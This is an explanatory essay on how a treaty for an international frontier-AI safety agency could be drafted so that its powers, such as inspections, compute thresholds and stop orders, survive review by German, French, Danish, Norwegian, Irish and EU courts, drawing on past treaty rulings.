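# Designing an international AI agency to withstand European constitutional review

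## What an international AI agency would do and which courts could stop it

An international AI agency is a proposed treaty organisation that would set safety rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and check that states and companies follow them. The closest existing bodies are the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants. An AI agency would deal mostly with private companies, their data centres and their trade secrets, and some of its advocates want it to be able to halt a company's work. Several European courts limit how much power of that kind a government may give an outside body, so a treaty that ignores those limits can fail even after it is signed.

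The idea gained broad government backing on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal in time for the UN's high-level week. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the President of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the time the Dutch government published its own copy on 22 September, 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, The Next Web, 2026).

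The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a response, such as the ability to break into a defended computer network without human help.

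Stanciuc summarised the request as a body to verify compliance, but the leaders wrote "enable verification", which is weaker. The difference matters legally because an agency that enables verification could confine itself to agreeing test methods and training national inspectors, while one that verifies compliance would probably carry out inspections with its own staff. In a Finnish press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb spoke of bodies able to set standards and follow their verification, which is closer to the weaker reading. Agence France-Presse, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the appeal as a call for binding safety measures. That description fits the testing duty for companies better than the institution, which UN members are only to explore.

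Germany, Denmark, Ireland and Norway signed. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, China, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, and Italy was not on the launch list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) reports that four days after the launch, President Emmanuel Macron argued in front of Pope Leo XIV for an "international organisation" that would keep a few actors from controlling the most powerful models. It also reports that French politicians disagree over the form. Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the left-wing party La France insoumise welcomed the plan as a world authority for AI. The Socialist leader Olivier Faure preferred a yearly meeting of leaders and experts, modelled on the climate summits, with a national authority to test AI systems before they reach the market.

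Governments discussed the subject through the autumn without settling what an agency should be. On 9 November France launched the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Six countries and ten companies signed, and the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text is too weak. It contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Three days later the UK and Norway issued the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers international governance among other topics. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham,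 had said in September that he hoped to broker a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

The European Commission has also renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. A co-chair of a UN session recalled Secretary-General António Guterres asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to the UN's transcript.

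The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are further from joining. The US government sees no need for global controls, while the Chinese government does not oppose oversight within the UN, The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Without the United States, an agency could inspect few of the largest training sites. It would still need European ratification, and the European constitutional problem is much the same whichever other countries join.

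### What there is to verify

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, often lasting weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a run by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of text fragments in the training data (its tokens), then multiplying the result by six. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

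A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Drafters like such thresholds because a company can calculate the number before it trains the model, and because large computations need chips and electricity that outsiders can measure. The drawback is that a threshold doesn't measure danger directly. Better methods produce more capable models from the same computation, so a threshold that is sensible when states sign the treaty may be far too high three years later. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower it, and who should have that power is a constitutional question.

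Verification means checking whether a party keeps the agreement, through declarations, monitoring, inspection or technical means. How fast it must work depends on the hardware. If one AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic figure for Nvidia's H100, a thousand chips need about 29 days to complete 10²⁴ operations, and ten thousand need about three. A two-week legal procedure would end about halfway through the smaller cluster's run, but long after the larger cluster had finished. Every safeguard that a court might demand must therefore fit within the length of the run, unless the agency learns of the run before it starts.

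### From standards to stop orders

Setting standards is the weakest function an agency could have. The agency would publish definitions, test methods and safety limits, and each state would decide whether to turn them into law. Hardly any constitutional court would object to this, so long as the standards do not bind anyone automatically.

Declarations would go further by requiring states, or companies through their states, to report large data centres, stocks of chips and planned training runs above a threshold. The agency would compare these reports with one another and with information from other sources. Companies would have to disclose commercially sensitive information, so the treaty needs rules on secrecy. Declarations are also only as reliable as the people who make them. The signatories of the open letter in Uuk's newsletter complain that the most demanding duties in Europe's rules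 rest on what AI companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

The agency's inspectors might visit a declared data centre on a routine schedule. They might also carry out a challenge inspection, arriving at short notice at a suspected site because another party has asked for it. The two sides usually protect secrets through managed access, agreeing limits on what the inspector sees that still allow the inspector's question to be answered. The constitutional difficulties become serious with inspections, because a foreign official may want to enter private premises, copy records and question staff.

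The agency's strongest power is the stop order, a binding instruction to halt a training run or a deployment. It may cost a company a great deal of money based on a suspicion, and it may come from officials whom voters in the company's country cannot remove.

This ranking is a fair guide to how much the agency can achieve but a less reliable guide to legal risk, which depends heavily on whom the agency addresses. A stop order sent to the German government, which then decides how to act under German law, may be easier to defend than a modest inspection in which agency staff open a server room on their own authority.

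### A strong design to measure against

A design that puts verification ahead of nearly everything else helps show the trade-offs of each safeguard. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that works on AI risk, published such a design in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The draft assumes a coalition led by the United States and China, which do not trust each other, so it requires heavy verification.

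Under the draft, parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the AI Act's figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be allowed, but they would have to be reported in advance to the agreement's technical body, which could monitor them. Parties would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster below this limit would be little use for a banned run.

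The inspection powers are broad. International staff would continuously verify on site how chips in declared facilities are used. Parties would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside selected organisations to check compliance with these restrictions. A party that suspects a secret cluster could request a challenge inspection. If monitoring of a permitted run revealed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

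Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and the September signatories did not ask for anything close to it. The agreement is still a useful benchmark because it contains almost every power a European court might question: entry to premises, access to records, interviews with employees, and orders to halt lawful work.

### Why a treaty can be unconstitutional

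When a government signs a treaty, it makes a promise to other governments, but its own constitution determines whether it had the right to make that promise, including who must consent and what nobody may give away. Under the international law of treaties, a state normally cannot use its constitution to justify breaking a treaty. The exception covers only a manifest violation of a fundamentally important rule about the state's power to conclude treaties. A state that ratifies a treaty and then loses in its constitutional court therefore has to break either the treaty or its constitution, withdraw, or renegotiate.

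In February 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court blocked Germany's ratification of the treaty creating the Unified Patent Court, an international court for patent disputes. It declared void the approval act, the national law by which parliament consents to a treaty, because the Bundestag had passed it without the two-thirds majority it considered necessary. The Bundestag had to vote again.

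Much depends on whether a state promises to act or transfers the power to act. Suppose a draft contains this clause: "Each party shall ensure that nobody on its territory carries out a training run above 10²⁴ operations." The state has promised a result, so its parliament passes a law, a national authority enforces it, and a company that disagrees goes to a national court. Suppose instead that the clause reads: "The agency may order any operator to halt a training run, and the order binds the operator on delivery." Lawyers call this a transfer of sovereign powers, which means letting an international body take decisions that bind people or authorities inside a state without a further national decision.

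Many treaties fall between these two. For example, a clause might require the national authority to halt a run within 48 hours of the agency's request. A national official would sign the order, but if that official may never refuse, a court could well conclude that the agency made the real decision. Deciding how much discretion the official needs is one of the harder drafting problems in this field.

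In January 1999 the French Constitutional Council reviewed the statute of the International Criminal Court and objected, among other things, to the prosecutor's power to carry out certain investigative steps on French soil without French judicial authorities. Those steps are similar to inspections. France had to amend its constitution before it could ratify the treaty.

### The courts

Eight courts matter most for the design. They differ in how and when a case can reach them, and they also protect different things.

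| Court | What it guards |
|---|---|
| German Federal Constitutional Court | Voters' right to a parliament that still decides important matters, the limits of the powers that parliament conferred, and the unamendable core of the constitution |
| French Constitutional Council | The essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty; a treaty that infringes them requires a constitutional amendment before ratification |
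| Italian Constitutional Court | The supreme principles of the constitution and inviolable human rights, even against international obligations |
| Danish Supreme Court | The rule that parliament may delegate powers to international bodies only to a specified extent |
| Irish Supreme Court | The people's sovereignty, which the government and parliament may not give away without a referendum |
| Norwegian Supreme Court | The special parliamentary procedure, with a three-quarters majority, for transfers of power that are more than slightly intrusive |
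| EU Court of Justice | The division of powers between the EU and its member states, and the independence of EU law from outside tribunals |
| European Court of Human Rights | The rights of people and companies under the European Convention on Human Rights, including when a state carries out an international body's decision |

The EU already regulates frontier models through the AI Act, so its member states may not be free to conclude an AI treaty on their own. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on whether they are. The European Court of Human Rights cannot annul a treaty, but it can find a state in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights for obeying an international body. It is more lenient if the body provides "equivalent protection", meaning protection of fundamental rights to a standard essentially comparable with the Convention's own. The court has accepted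 that the EU does this. For a new agency with no courts and no track record, the treaty itself would have to provide that protection.

No court has ruled on an AI agency, so any claim about how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court or Ireland's Supreme Court would decide on a stop order is an inference from other judgments. Those judgments concern the EU treaties, the patent court, the International Criminal Court, a trade agreement with its investment tribunals, and European regulators of energy and railways. Only some of these arrangements closely resemble an AI inspectorate.

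### Five safeguards

Five safeguards relevant to an AI agency recur in those judgments. The first is enumerated powers, on which the others depend. The treaty gives a closed list of what the agency may do and leaves everything else to the states. Without such a list, no court can tell when the agency acts ultra vires, that is, beyond the powers the states conferred. But a closed list is rigid, and the technology changes within months.

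Under national execution, a domestic body called the national authority acts between the agency and the company. Its officials accompany the inspectors and carry out the agency's decisions, with a judge's warrant where the law requires one. This probably does more than any other safeguard to keep the treaty a promise by the state to act rather than a transfer of its powers. It also adds the most delay, and a government that wants to protect its own leading company can use it to stall.

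Parliamentary approval governs how a threshold can be lowered or a power added after ratification. The rules will lag behind AI models if every parliament must vote on every change, but if no change needs a vote, the original approval act begins to look like consent to any future change.

Remedies let companies and individuals challenge an inspection or a stop order. But if an order is suspended while a challenge is heard, the AI training run it was meant to stop may finish. A state's right to withdraw from the agency reassures courts that the state can take back the sovereign powers it delegated, but a state could also use that right to leave just before inspectors find a violation.

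## Choosing the constitutional route to ratification

The majority a treaty needs depends on how its drafters word the agency's powers. A state can usually ratify with an ordinary law if it only promises to regulate its own companies. If the agency may bind people or authorities inside the state directly, some constitutions require a much larger majority or a referendum. If a clause contradicts the constitution, the state has to amend the constitution first or stay out of the treaty.

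| Country | The state promises to act | The agency receives sovereign powers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary federal law (Article 59(2)) | Ordinary federal law (Article 24(1)). Two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and of the Bundesrat's votes if the treaty has close ties to the EU and changes the constitution in substance (Article 23(1)) |
| France | Ordinary law (Article 53) | Ordinary law, unless the Constitutional Council finds a conflict. Then a constitutional amendment must come first (Article 54) |
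| Denmark | Ordinary majority in the Folketing, the parliament (section 19) | Five-sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority followed by a referendum (section 20) |
| Norway | Ordinary majority in the Storting, the parliament (Article 26) | Three-quarters of the votes, with at least two-thirds of members present (Article 115) |

Germany is more permissive about transferring sovereign powers than its reputation suggests. Article 24(1) of its constitution, the Basic Law, allows an ordinary law to transfer them to an international organisation, so a treaty clause that lets the agency issue stop orders binding companies directly may need no more votes than a tax treaty. In Denmark, the same clause would need 150 of the 179 votes in parliament. In Norway, 43 of the 169 members of parliament could block it if all were present, although an ordinary majority can approve minor transfers.

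France is the hardest to predict. Article 53 requires a law for any treaty that concerns an international organisation or commits public money, and a treaty creating an AI agency would do both. The constitution must be amended first if the treaty interferes with the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty. According to *The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'* (2021), the Constitutional Council has never listed the matters this test protects or given criteria for identifying them. The only consistent factor is France's freedom of action. The Council tends to accept a commitment if France can leave the treaty or invoke an emergency exception, and if the Council can review any later extension.

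All parties sign the same text, so the strictest parliament tends to shape it. To avoid this, drafters could put standards, declarations and inspections led by national authorities in a main convention, and any power to bind companies directly in an optional protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency did something similar in 1997, when it offered states an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. But a state with something to hide can decline the protocol.

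### When a court can step in

In France the President, the Prime Minister, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can refer a treaty to the Constitutional Council as soon as France has signed it. President Jacques Chirac referred the EU's draft constitution on the day of its signature in October 2004, and the Council ruled 21 days later. The Council's *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017), on the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA), came more than five months after deputies referred the agreement on 22 February. Since 60 deputies are enough, a medium-sized opposition party can start the review whether or not the government wants it.

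Germany has no equivalent procedure. Review usually begins with a constitutional complaint against the approval act. According to Wendel's *Constitutional core areas and European law*, virtually every German citizen can bring one over a new step in European integration. The complaint can be filed only after both chambers have voted, but the Federal Constitutional Court will hear it before the Federal President signs the act. The court allows this because, as its *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021) explains, the treaty binds Germany internationally once Germany deposits its ratification, and a later judgment might come too late to undo that.

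The President customarily withholds the signature while a serious complaint is pending. A complainant can therefore delay ratification for months or years without winning an injunction or the case.

Under the 2021 order, complainants relying on the right to democracy must show, for example, that the new body could decide the extent of its own powers, that parliament has given it open-ended powers without safeguards, or that the Bundestag would lose much of its power, especially over the budget. They could also show that the body lacks minimum democratic legitimation and oversight. Doubts about the independence of the body's judges are not enough unless the complainant connects them to democracy. The court developed these tests for the EU and bodies close to it. If it applied them to an AI agency, a vague mandate would probably be easier to attack than a severe but precisely defined power.

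Danish and Norwegian courts have tended to rule years after a transfer of powers was approved. The Danish Supreme Court decided on the Maastricht Treaty in 1998, five years after Denmark had ratified it. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 on a transfer of energy powers that the Storting, Norway's parliament, had approved in 2018. With a similar delay, an agency could have been inspecting Danish or Norwegian data centres for years before a court ruled. The Storting can avoid this by asking the Supreme Court for an advance opinion under Article 83 of the constitution, as it did over an EU railway package that the court dealt with in 2021.

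### Who signs for the EU's members

Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU alone may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The AI Act contains common rules on frontier models, so the EU alone could have the power to conclude a treaty on testing and incident reports. When the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, the EU signed it and no member state signed separately.

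That convention has no inspectorate, however. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. An agency whose inspectors enter data centres, some of which also serve armed forces, would probably involve both EU and national powers. The treaty creating it would therefore likely be a mixed agreement, which the EU and each of its member states must ratify.

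This division affects the national tests, though not always in the same direction. In the CETA case, the French Council applied its full sovereignty test only to clauses within shared or national competence. For clauses within the EU's exclusive competence, it asked only whether they called into question a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity, which is much harder for an objector to establish. *"In Between Seats"… The Conseil constitutionnel and the CETA* describes the judges' remaining room for manoeuvre as very narrow. Placing more of an AI treaty under EU competence might therefore make it easier to ratify in France, but in Germany it could bring the treaty under Article 23 and its two-thirds majority requirement.

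To settle the EU questions early, a member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court of Justice under Article 218(11) TFEU whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties. Recent opinions have usually taken between a year and a half and a little over two years.

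### The Unified Patent Court

The plan for a common European patent court failed at both levels before it succeeded. In March 2011 the Court of Justice rejected an early draft, largely because it would have taken patent cases away from national courts, which could then no longer have referred questions of EU law in those cases to the Court of Justice. Governments redesigned the project as a court common to EU member states and signed the agreement on 19 February 2013. A research note by the Bundestag's Europe department explains that the court could start work only after the three states with the most patent cases, including Germany, had ratified the agreement.

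Denmark treated the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court as a transfer of sovereign powers from the start. The government could not get the required five-sixths majority in the Folketing, so it held a referendum in May 2014, in which 62.5% voted yes. The German government assumed that a simple majority was enough. The Bundestag passed the approval act unanimously in March 2017, but only about 35 members were present, and a two-thirds majority would have required 420 of its 630 members. Hilge and Klopschinski report in *The German Law Ratifying the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* that a private person filed a complaint on 31 March, arguing that the act needed a two-thirds majority. The President withheld his signature, and nearly three years passed before the Federal Constitutional Court ruled.

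On 13 February 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voted five to three to declare void the act approving the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court. The court's own summary, *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020), explains the reasoning in two steps. First, the agreement was so close to the EU's programme of integration that Article 23 of the Basic Law applied. Only EU members could join, the new court had to apply EU law, EU institutions had pushed the project, and the agreement replaced an EU treaty procedure that governments couldn't use because they lacked unanimity. Second, the agreement changed the Basic Law in substance because it took cases away from the courts to which the Basic Law assigns judicial power. Together these points meant that the act needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

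The ruling also gave citizens a new right to insist that parliament follow the correct procedure when it transfers powers. The majority reasoned that a state can rarely take back such powers on its own. The three dissenting judges replied that the lack of a two-thirds majority does not deprive the right to vote of its substance, since the Bundestag had plainly meant to approve the transfer. They predicted that politicians would now seek two-thirds for almost any treaty near the EU, including many that Article 24(1) used to cover. Fickentscher (2020), in *Requirements for the delegation of sovereign rights to the European Union*, defends the majority, arguing that a handful of members cannot represent the will of the citizens on a transfer that the citizens may never be able to reverse. This is a fair answer on principle, but the dissenters' forecast still matters to a drafter, because a government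 planning a treaty will worry more about the next complaint than about which judges had the better argument.

Germany could correct the defect without changing the agreement. The Bundestag passed a second act on 26 November 2020, this time with the required two-thirds majority, and the Bundesrat followed on 18 December. Bristows' *German court paves the way for UPC ratification* (2021) reports that opponents filed two new complaints two days later. One raised a question the judges had posed in 2020, whether Germany could join a court bound to give EU law unconditional primacy. The President again waited to sign the act. On 23 June 2021 the court refused to suspend it because the complainants had not properly substantiated any violation of their rights. Germany deposited its ratification in February 2023, and the patent court opened on 1 June 2023, more than ten years after the agreement was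 signed.

German litigation and the second vote took up a little over four of those ten years. Governments had let four years pass before the Bundestag first voted. Britain, another of the three states that had to ratify, did so in 2018 but withdrew in 2020 after Brexit.

A worldwide AI agency would lack most of the features that brought the patent court under Article 23. Any state could join, and the agency would not replace an EU procedure. Drafters can separate the agency further from the EU by defining terms in the treaty itself rather than borrowing them from the AI Act, and by not using an EU office as an organ of the agency. A treaty open only to EU members, with the Commission running inspections, would risk falling under Article 23 too.

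Even with a well-drafted global treaty, a cautious government would want a two-thirds majority. That is harder to reach in the Bundestag elected in February 2025 than it was in 2020. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together won 413 of the 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds, so the government would also need votes from the Left party or the far-right AfD to reach that majority.

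### France and the International Criminal Court

France signed the statute of the International Criminal Court on 18 July 1998. The President and the Prime Minister referred it to the Constitutional Council that December, before asking parliament to approve it. On 22 January 1999 the Council found three conflicts with the constitution, and the government proposed a one-sentence amendment in response. The bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle* (1999), reached parliament on 11 March, and the new Article 53-2 became law on 8 July, less than six months after the ruling. It allows France to recognise the court's jurisdiction under the conditions of "the treaty signed on 18 July 1998".

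The French objections went deeper than the German one because they concerned what the treaty did rather than how many members were present for the vote. France still ratified faster, because its government requested the ruling itself, before there was an approval act to strike down, and the Council identified the conflicts precisely enough for a one-sentence amendment to cover them. The amendment did not delay the statute, which entered into force two years after France ratified it in June 2000.

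The politics also favoured France's amendment for the International Criminal Court, because Chirac and his prime minister, Lionel Jospin, backed it together despite coming from rival camps. *Statute of the International Criminal Court* (Rudolf, 2000) describes the two procedures for such an amendment. After both chambers have passed the text, it goes either to a referendum or to a vote of the two chambers sitting together as the Congress, where it needs a three-fifths majority. French parties do not yet agree on what form an AI body should take, and three-fifths may be out of reach until they do. Article 53-2 is also limited to the treaty signed on a specific date. An amendment written in the same way for an AI agency would cover the treaty as signed, and a later expansion of the agency's mandate could need a new amendment.

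### How often courts stop treaties

The table counts the best-known rulings on treaties by the French, German and Irish courts and the EU's Court of Justice since 1987. A treaty appears more than once if several courts ruled on it.

| Result | Rulings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The court stopped the treaty, and governments later repaired the problem and joined | Single European Act (Ireland 1987), European Economic Area (EU 1991), Maastricht (France 1992), Amsterdam (France 1997), International Criminal Court (France 1999), UN protocol against the death penalty (France 2005), Lisbon (France 2007), draft patent court (EU 2011), Unified Patent Court (Germany 2020) | 9 |
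| The court stopped the treaty, and the state or the EU has not joined | Charter for Regional or Minority Languages (France 1999), EU constitution (France 2004), EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights (EU 2014) | 3 |
| The court accepted the treaty but required a change to an ordinary law before ratification | Lisbon (Germany 2009), CETA (Ireland 2022) | 2 |
| The court accepted the treaty on conditions | European Stability Mechanism (Germany 2012), fiscal compact (France 2012) | 2 |
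| The court let the treaty through | Maastricht (Germany 1993), CETA (France 2017), CETA (EU 2019) | 3 |

These 19 rulings overstate the danger for treaties in general, because governments ratify many treaties every year without court review. But an agency that can enter premises and halt a company's work would attract a challenge, so contested treaties are the right comparison. Courts stopped the treaty in 12 of the 19 rulings, and in nine of those cases governments still found a way to ratify. Seven of the 12 stops were French. They had become so routine for EU treaties that *L'AECG devant le Conseil constitutionnel* (2018) calls the Constitutional Council's demand for a prior amendment a traditional litany, which ended only with CETA.

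The exception is the languages charter, a Council of Europe treaty that protects languages such as Breton and Basque. In June 1999, 13 days before the Congress approved the criminal court amendment, the Constitutional Council found that the charter conflicted with the constitution in two ways. It gave rights to groups of speakers, contrary to the unity of the French people, and it gave a right to use other languages in public life, where the constitution requires French. Chirac declined to begin an amendment, the Senate rejected a later attempt in 2015, and France has not ratified the charter. France could have amended its constitution to ratify either treaty, but it did so only where its leading politicians wanted to.

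A delay in one country can also hold up everyone else. The Single European Act needed every member's ratification, so the Irish case postponed it for the whole European Community by six months.

Opinions differ on how great a risk the German court poses. In *A European Ministry of Finance*, Behre (2021) cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared the court to a dog that barks but never bites, because for decades it set strict limits in the abstract and then let each concrete EU measure pass. In May 2020, however, the court ruled that a European Central Bank bond-buying programme was ultra vires. Behre leaves open whether this was a single case or the start of a stricter line. In December 2022 the court upheld Germany's part in the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which supports the view that the 2020 ruling was a single case.

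Wendel thinks the court's threats do the greater harm. Germany has ratified every amendment to the EU treaties, but the court has identified areas where further transfers of power might violate the unamendable core of the constitution, including criminal law, the use of force and the budget. Politicians drop projects that would probably have survived review, because no ordinary amendment could rescue them if the court struck them down. Inspecting data centres appears to fall outside those areas, but criminal penalties set by the agency would fall within them, as would an uncapped duty to fund it.

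Drafters can take some comfort from the court's record on security. Starski (2025), in *Varying Degrees of Openness Towards the International and Supranational Legal Sphere*, describes case law that moves between boldness and restraint, and counts a 1984 judgment on NATO missiles among the rulings that show restraint in reviewing foreign policy. Judges might treat an AI treaty as security policy too, but a company whose training run the agency had stopped would argue that its own rights were at stake.

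The conditional approvals show that governments can sometimes satisfy a court with little effort. In September 2012 the German judges allowed the euro area's rescue fund on condition that Germany's liability could not rise above about €190 billion without its consent, and that the fund's secrecy rules would not keep information from parliament. Within weeks, the fund's members confirmed both points in a joint declaration. An AI agency will also have strict secrecy rules, and its drafters can include an exception for parliaments from the start.

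### A calendar and a safe order of steps

The calendar below assumes that by month 0 negotiators have settled the agency's organs, powers and remedies but are still arguing about thresholds. The intervals come from the cases above.

| Month | Step | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A member state or the Commission asks the Court of Justice for an opinion | The court assessed the patent court from a draft |
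| 20 | The court gives its opinion | Typical length of recent cases |
| 21 | Governments sign, and the French President refers the treaty the same day | EU constitution, 2004 |
| 22–26 | The French Council rules | 21 days in 2004, five months in 2017 |
| 28–32 | France amends its constitution, if it must | Under six months in 1999 |
| 31–36 | Parliaments in Germany, Denmark and Norway vote, with a Danish referendum if needed | Ten months for the second German patent act, 15 months for the Danish referendum |
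| 37–66 | The German court disposes of any complaint and Germany ratifies | Six months in 2021, almost three years in 2017–2020 |

Three years is therefore a good result, and five and a half years is a realistic bad one. Governments could save most of the first 20 months by signing at once and starting the national procedures while the Court of Justice prepares its opinion. If the opinion were negative, every parliament would have to vote again on a new text. That risk depends heavily on how companies can challenge the agency, because the negative opinions of 1991, 2011 and 2014 all concerned an outside court whose work could interfere with the Court of Justice's own. Governments could more safely sign before the opinion if the treaty sent companies to their national courts.

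Nobody in Germany or Denmark can obtain a court ruling before parliament votes. In Germany the safest substitute is a recorded vote in which two-thirds of all members approve the treaty, even if the government's lawyers think Article 24(1) is enough. The entry-into-force clause should require a set number of ratifications without naming Germany or any other European state, because otherwise a single complaint to Germany's constitutional court could keep the agency from opening anywhere.

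Some of the work can begin before ratification. The patent court's members used a separate protocol on provisional application to set up its committees and recruit judges early. But the German approval act covered both the protocol and the main agreement, so the complaints of December 2020 delayed both. For the AI agency, a separate act limited to hiring staff, agreeing test methods and training inspectors would give a complainant much less to challenge. Governments could also set up a preparatory commission instead of using provisional application. The preparatory commission for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has built and run a worldwide network of monitoring stations, although the treaty has never entered into force. It cannot carry out the treaty's on-site inspections, however. An AI commission could similarly prepare inspectors from month 21, but they would have no right to enter a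 data centre until the treaty was in force.

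## Writing a closed list of powers

An inspector's right to enter a data centre has to come from the treaty, and the German and Danish courts have explained how precisely a treaty must describe such powers. Both courts let a state transfer extensive powers, provided that parliament can tell from the text which powers it is transferring and that the new body cannot give itself more. The two leading judgments, from Germany in 1993 and Denmark in 1998, concern the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Weiler and Kocjan (2004) reprint English translations of both in *Principles of Constitutional Law*.

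### How precise the list must be

In 1993 the German judges required a "sufficiently precise specification" of the transferred rights and the planned programme of integration. They reasoned that without one, European bodies could use powers nobody had mentioned, and parliament's consent would amount to a "general authorisation". This requirement would rule out a clause allowing an AI agency to "regulate frontier AI", because members of the Bundestag could not tell whether they were voting for test standards or a power to shut down data centres.

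The court requires less precision in a treaty than in a domestic statute, because governments have to negotiate a treaty's wording. Parliament must still be able to foresee Germany's duties, and especially any acts that will bind people inside Germany directly. An AI treaty must therefore list the inspectors' power to copy training records, but it need not specify the software they will use to read them.

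The court also held that an aim can help to interpret a power but cannot create or extend one. It accepted Maastricht's sweeping aims because the powers came from specific articles. The preamble of an AI treaty can therefore include the aim of preventing a global catastrophe, so long as the agency cannot rely on that aim to inspect a chip factory that no article mentions. The court added that if European institutions stretched a power so far that they were in effect amending the treaty, the result would not bind Germany.

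In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court prohibited any "blanket empowerment" to exercise public authority. It also prohibited the transfer of Kompetenz-Kompetenz, a body's power to decide on its own powers. A clause allowing the agency's board to "take on further tasks as technology requires" would plainly break this rule. Letting the board define "frontier model" as it likes would also break it, though less obviously, because the board could expand every power that uses the term by broadening the definition.

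In the Lisbon judgment, the judges also accepted that international bodies develop some independence and read their powers generously. They cited a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that the United Nations could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, although its charter did not say so. But they objected to powers that states transfer in an unspecified way or "with a view to further dynamic development", and to a body that decides without outside control what its treaty means. The agency's list therefore needs a rule giving someone outside the agency the final decision on what the list means.

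These two judgments are about the EU, and a worldwide agency would probably fall under a different article of the German constitution. The standard is unlikely to be much lower, though, because for the precision requirement the court relied on earlier decisions about Eurocontrol (the European air traffic organisation) and NATO missiles, neither of which concerned the EU.

The Danish constitution allows parliament to delegate powers only "to a certain specified extent", in the translation used in the Danish Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Judgment* (2013) on the Lisbon Treaty. In 1998 the court interpreted this phrase as requiring a "positive delimitation" of both the fields in which a body may act and the nature of its powers. A treaty that gave an AI agency "responsibility for large training runs" would define its field without saying what the agency may do there. If the treaty said only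 that the agency "may inspect premises and issue orders", the agency could use those powers in any field.

The Danish judges were otherwise permissive. They allowed broad categories, left room for discretion and interpretation, and rejected the argument that Denmark may delegate only minor powers. But they held that an international organisation may not specify its own powers, and that it may not receive a power to act against the Danish constitution, because Danish authorities don't have that power themselves. In 2013 the Danish Supreme Court added that parliament need not specify the organisation's internal structure or voting rules. Drafters facing a Danish vote should therefore focus on defining what inspectors can demand, and can define the agency's committees less precisely.

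### Why a general clause fails

Negotiators will be tempted to write a sentence such as "The agency may take all measures necessary for AI safety," because nobody can list today every measure an agency will need in ten years, and a missing power could matter a great deal in an emergency.

Almost every word of the clause fails the German and Danish tests. "All measures" doesn't limit the kind of power, so it covers publishing a test method, seizing chips and banning a line of research. "Necessary" lets the agency judge the extent of its own authority. "AI safety" is an aim that could include anything from bioweapons to a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

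A defender of the clause could point out that courts have accepted something similar. Article 235 of the European Community treaty let the Council, made up of the member governments, take "appropriate measures" to attain a Community objective when the treaty did not provide the necessary powers. The Danish Supreme Court and the German court both upheld their countries' membership with that article in place. The German judges even accepted an independent central bank, although they found that it almost eliminated voters' influence over monetary policy. Behre notes that they later accepted every rescue measure of the euro crisis.

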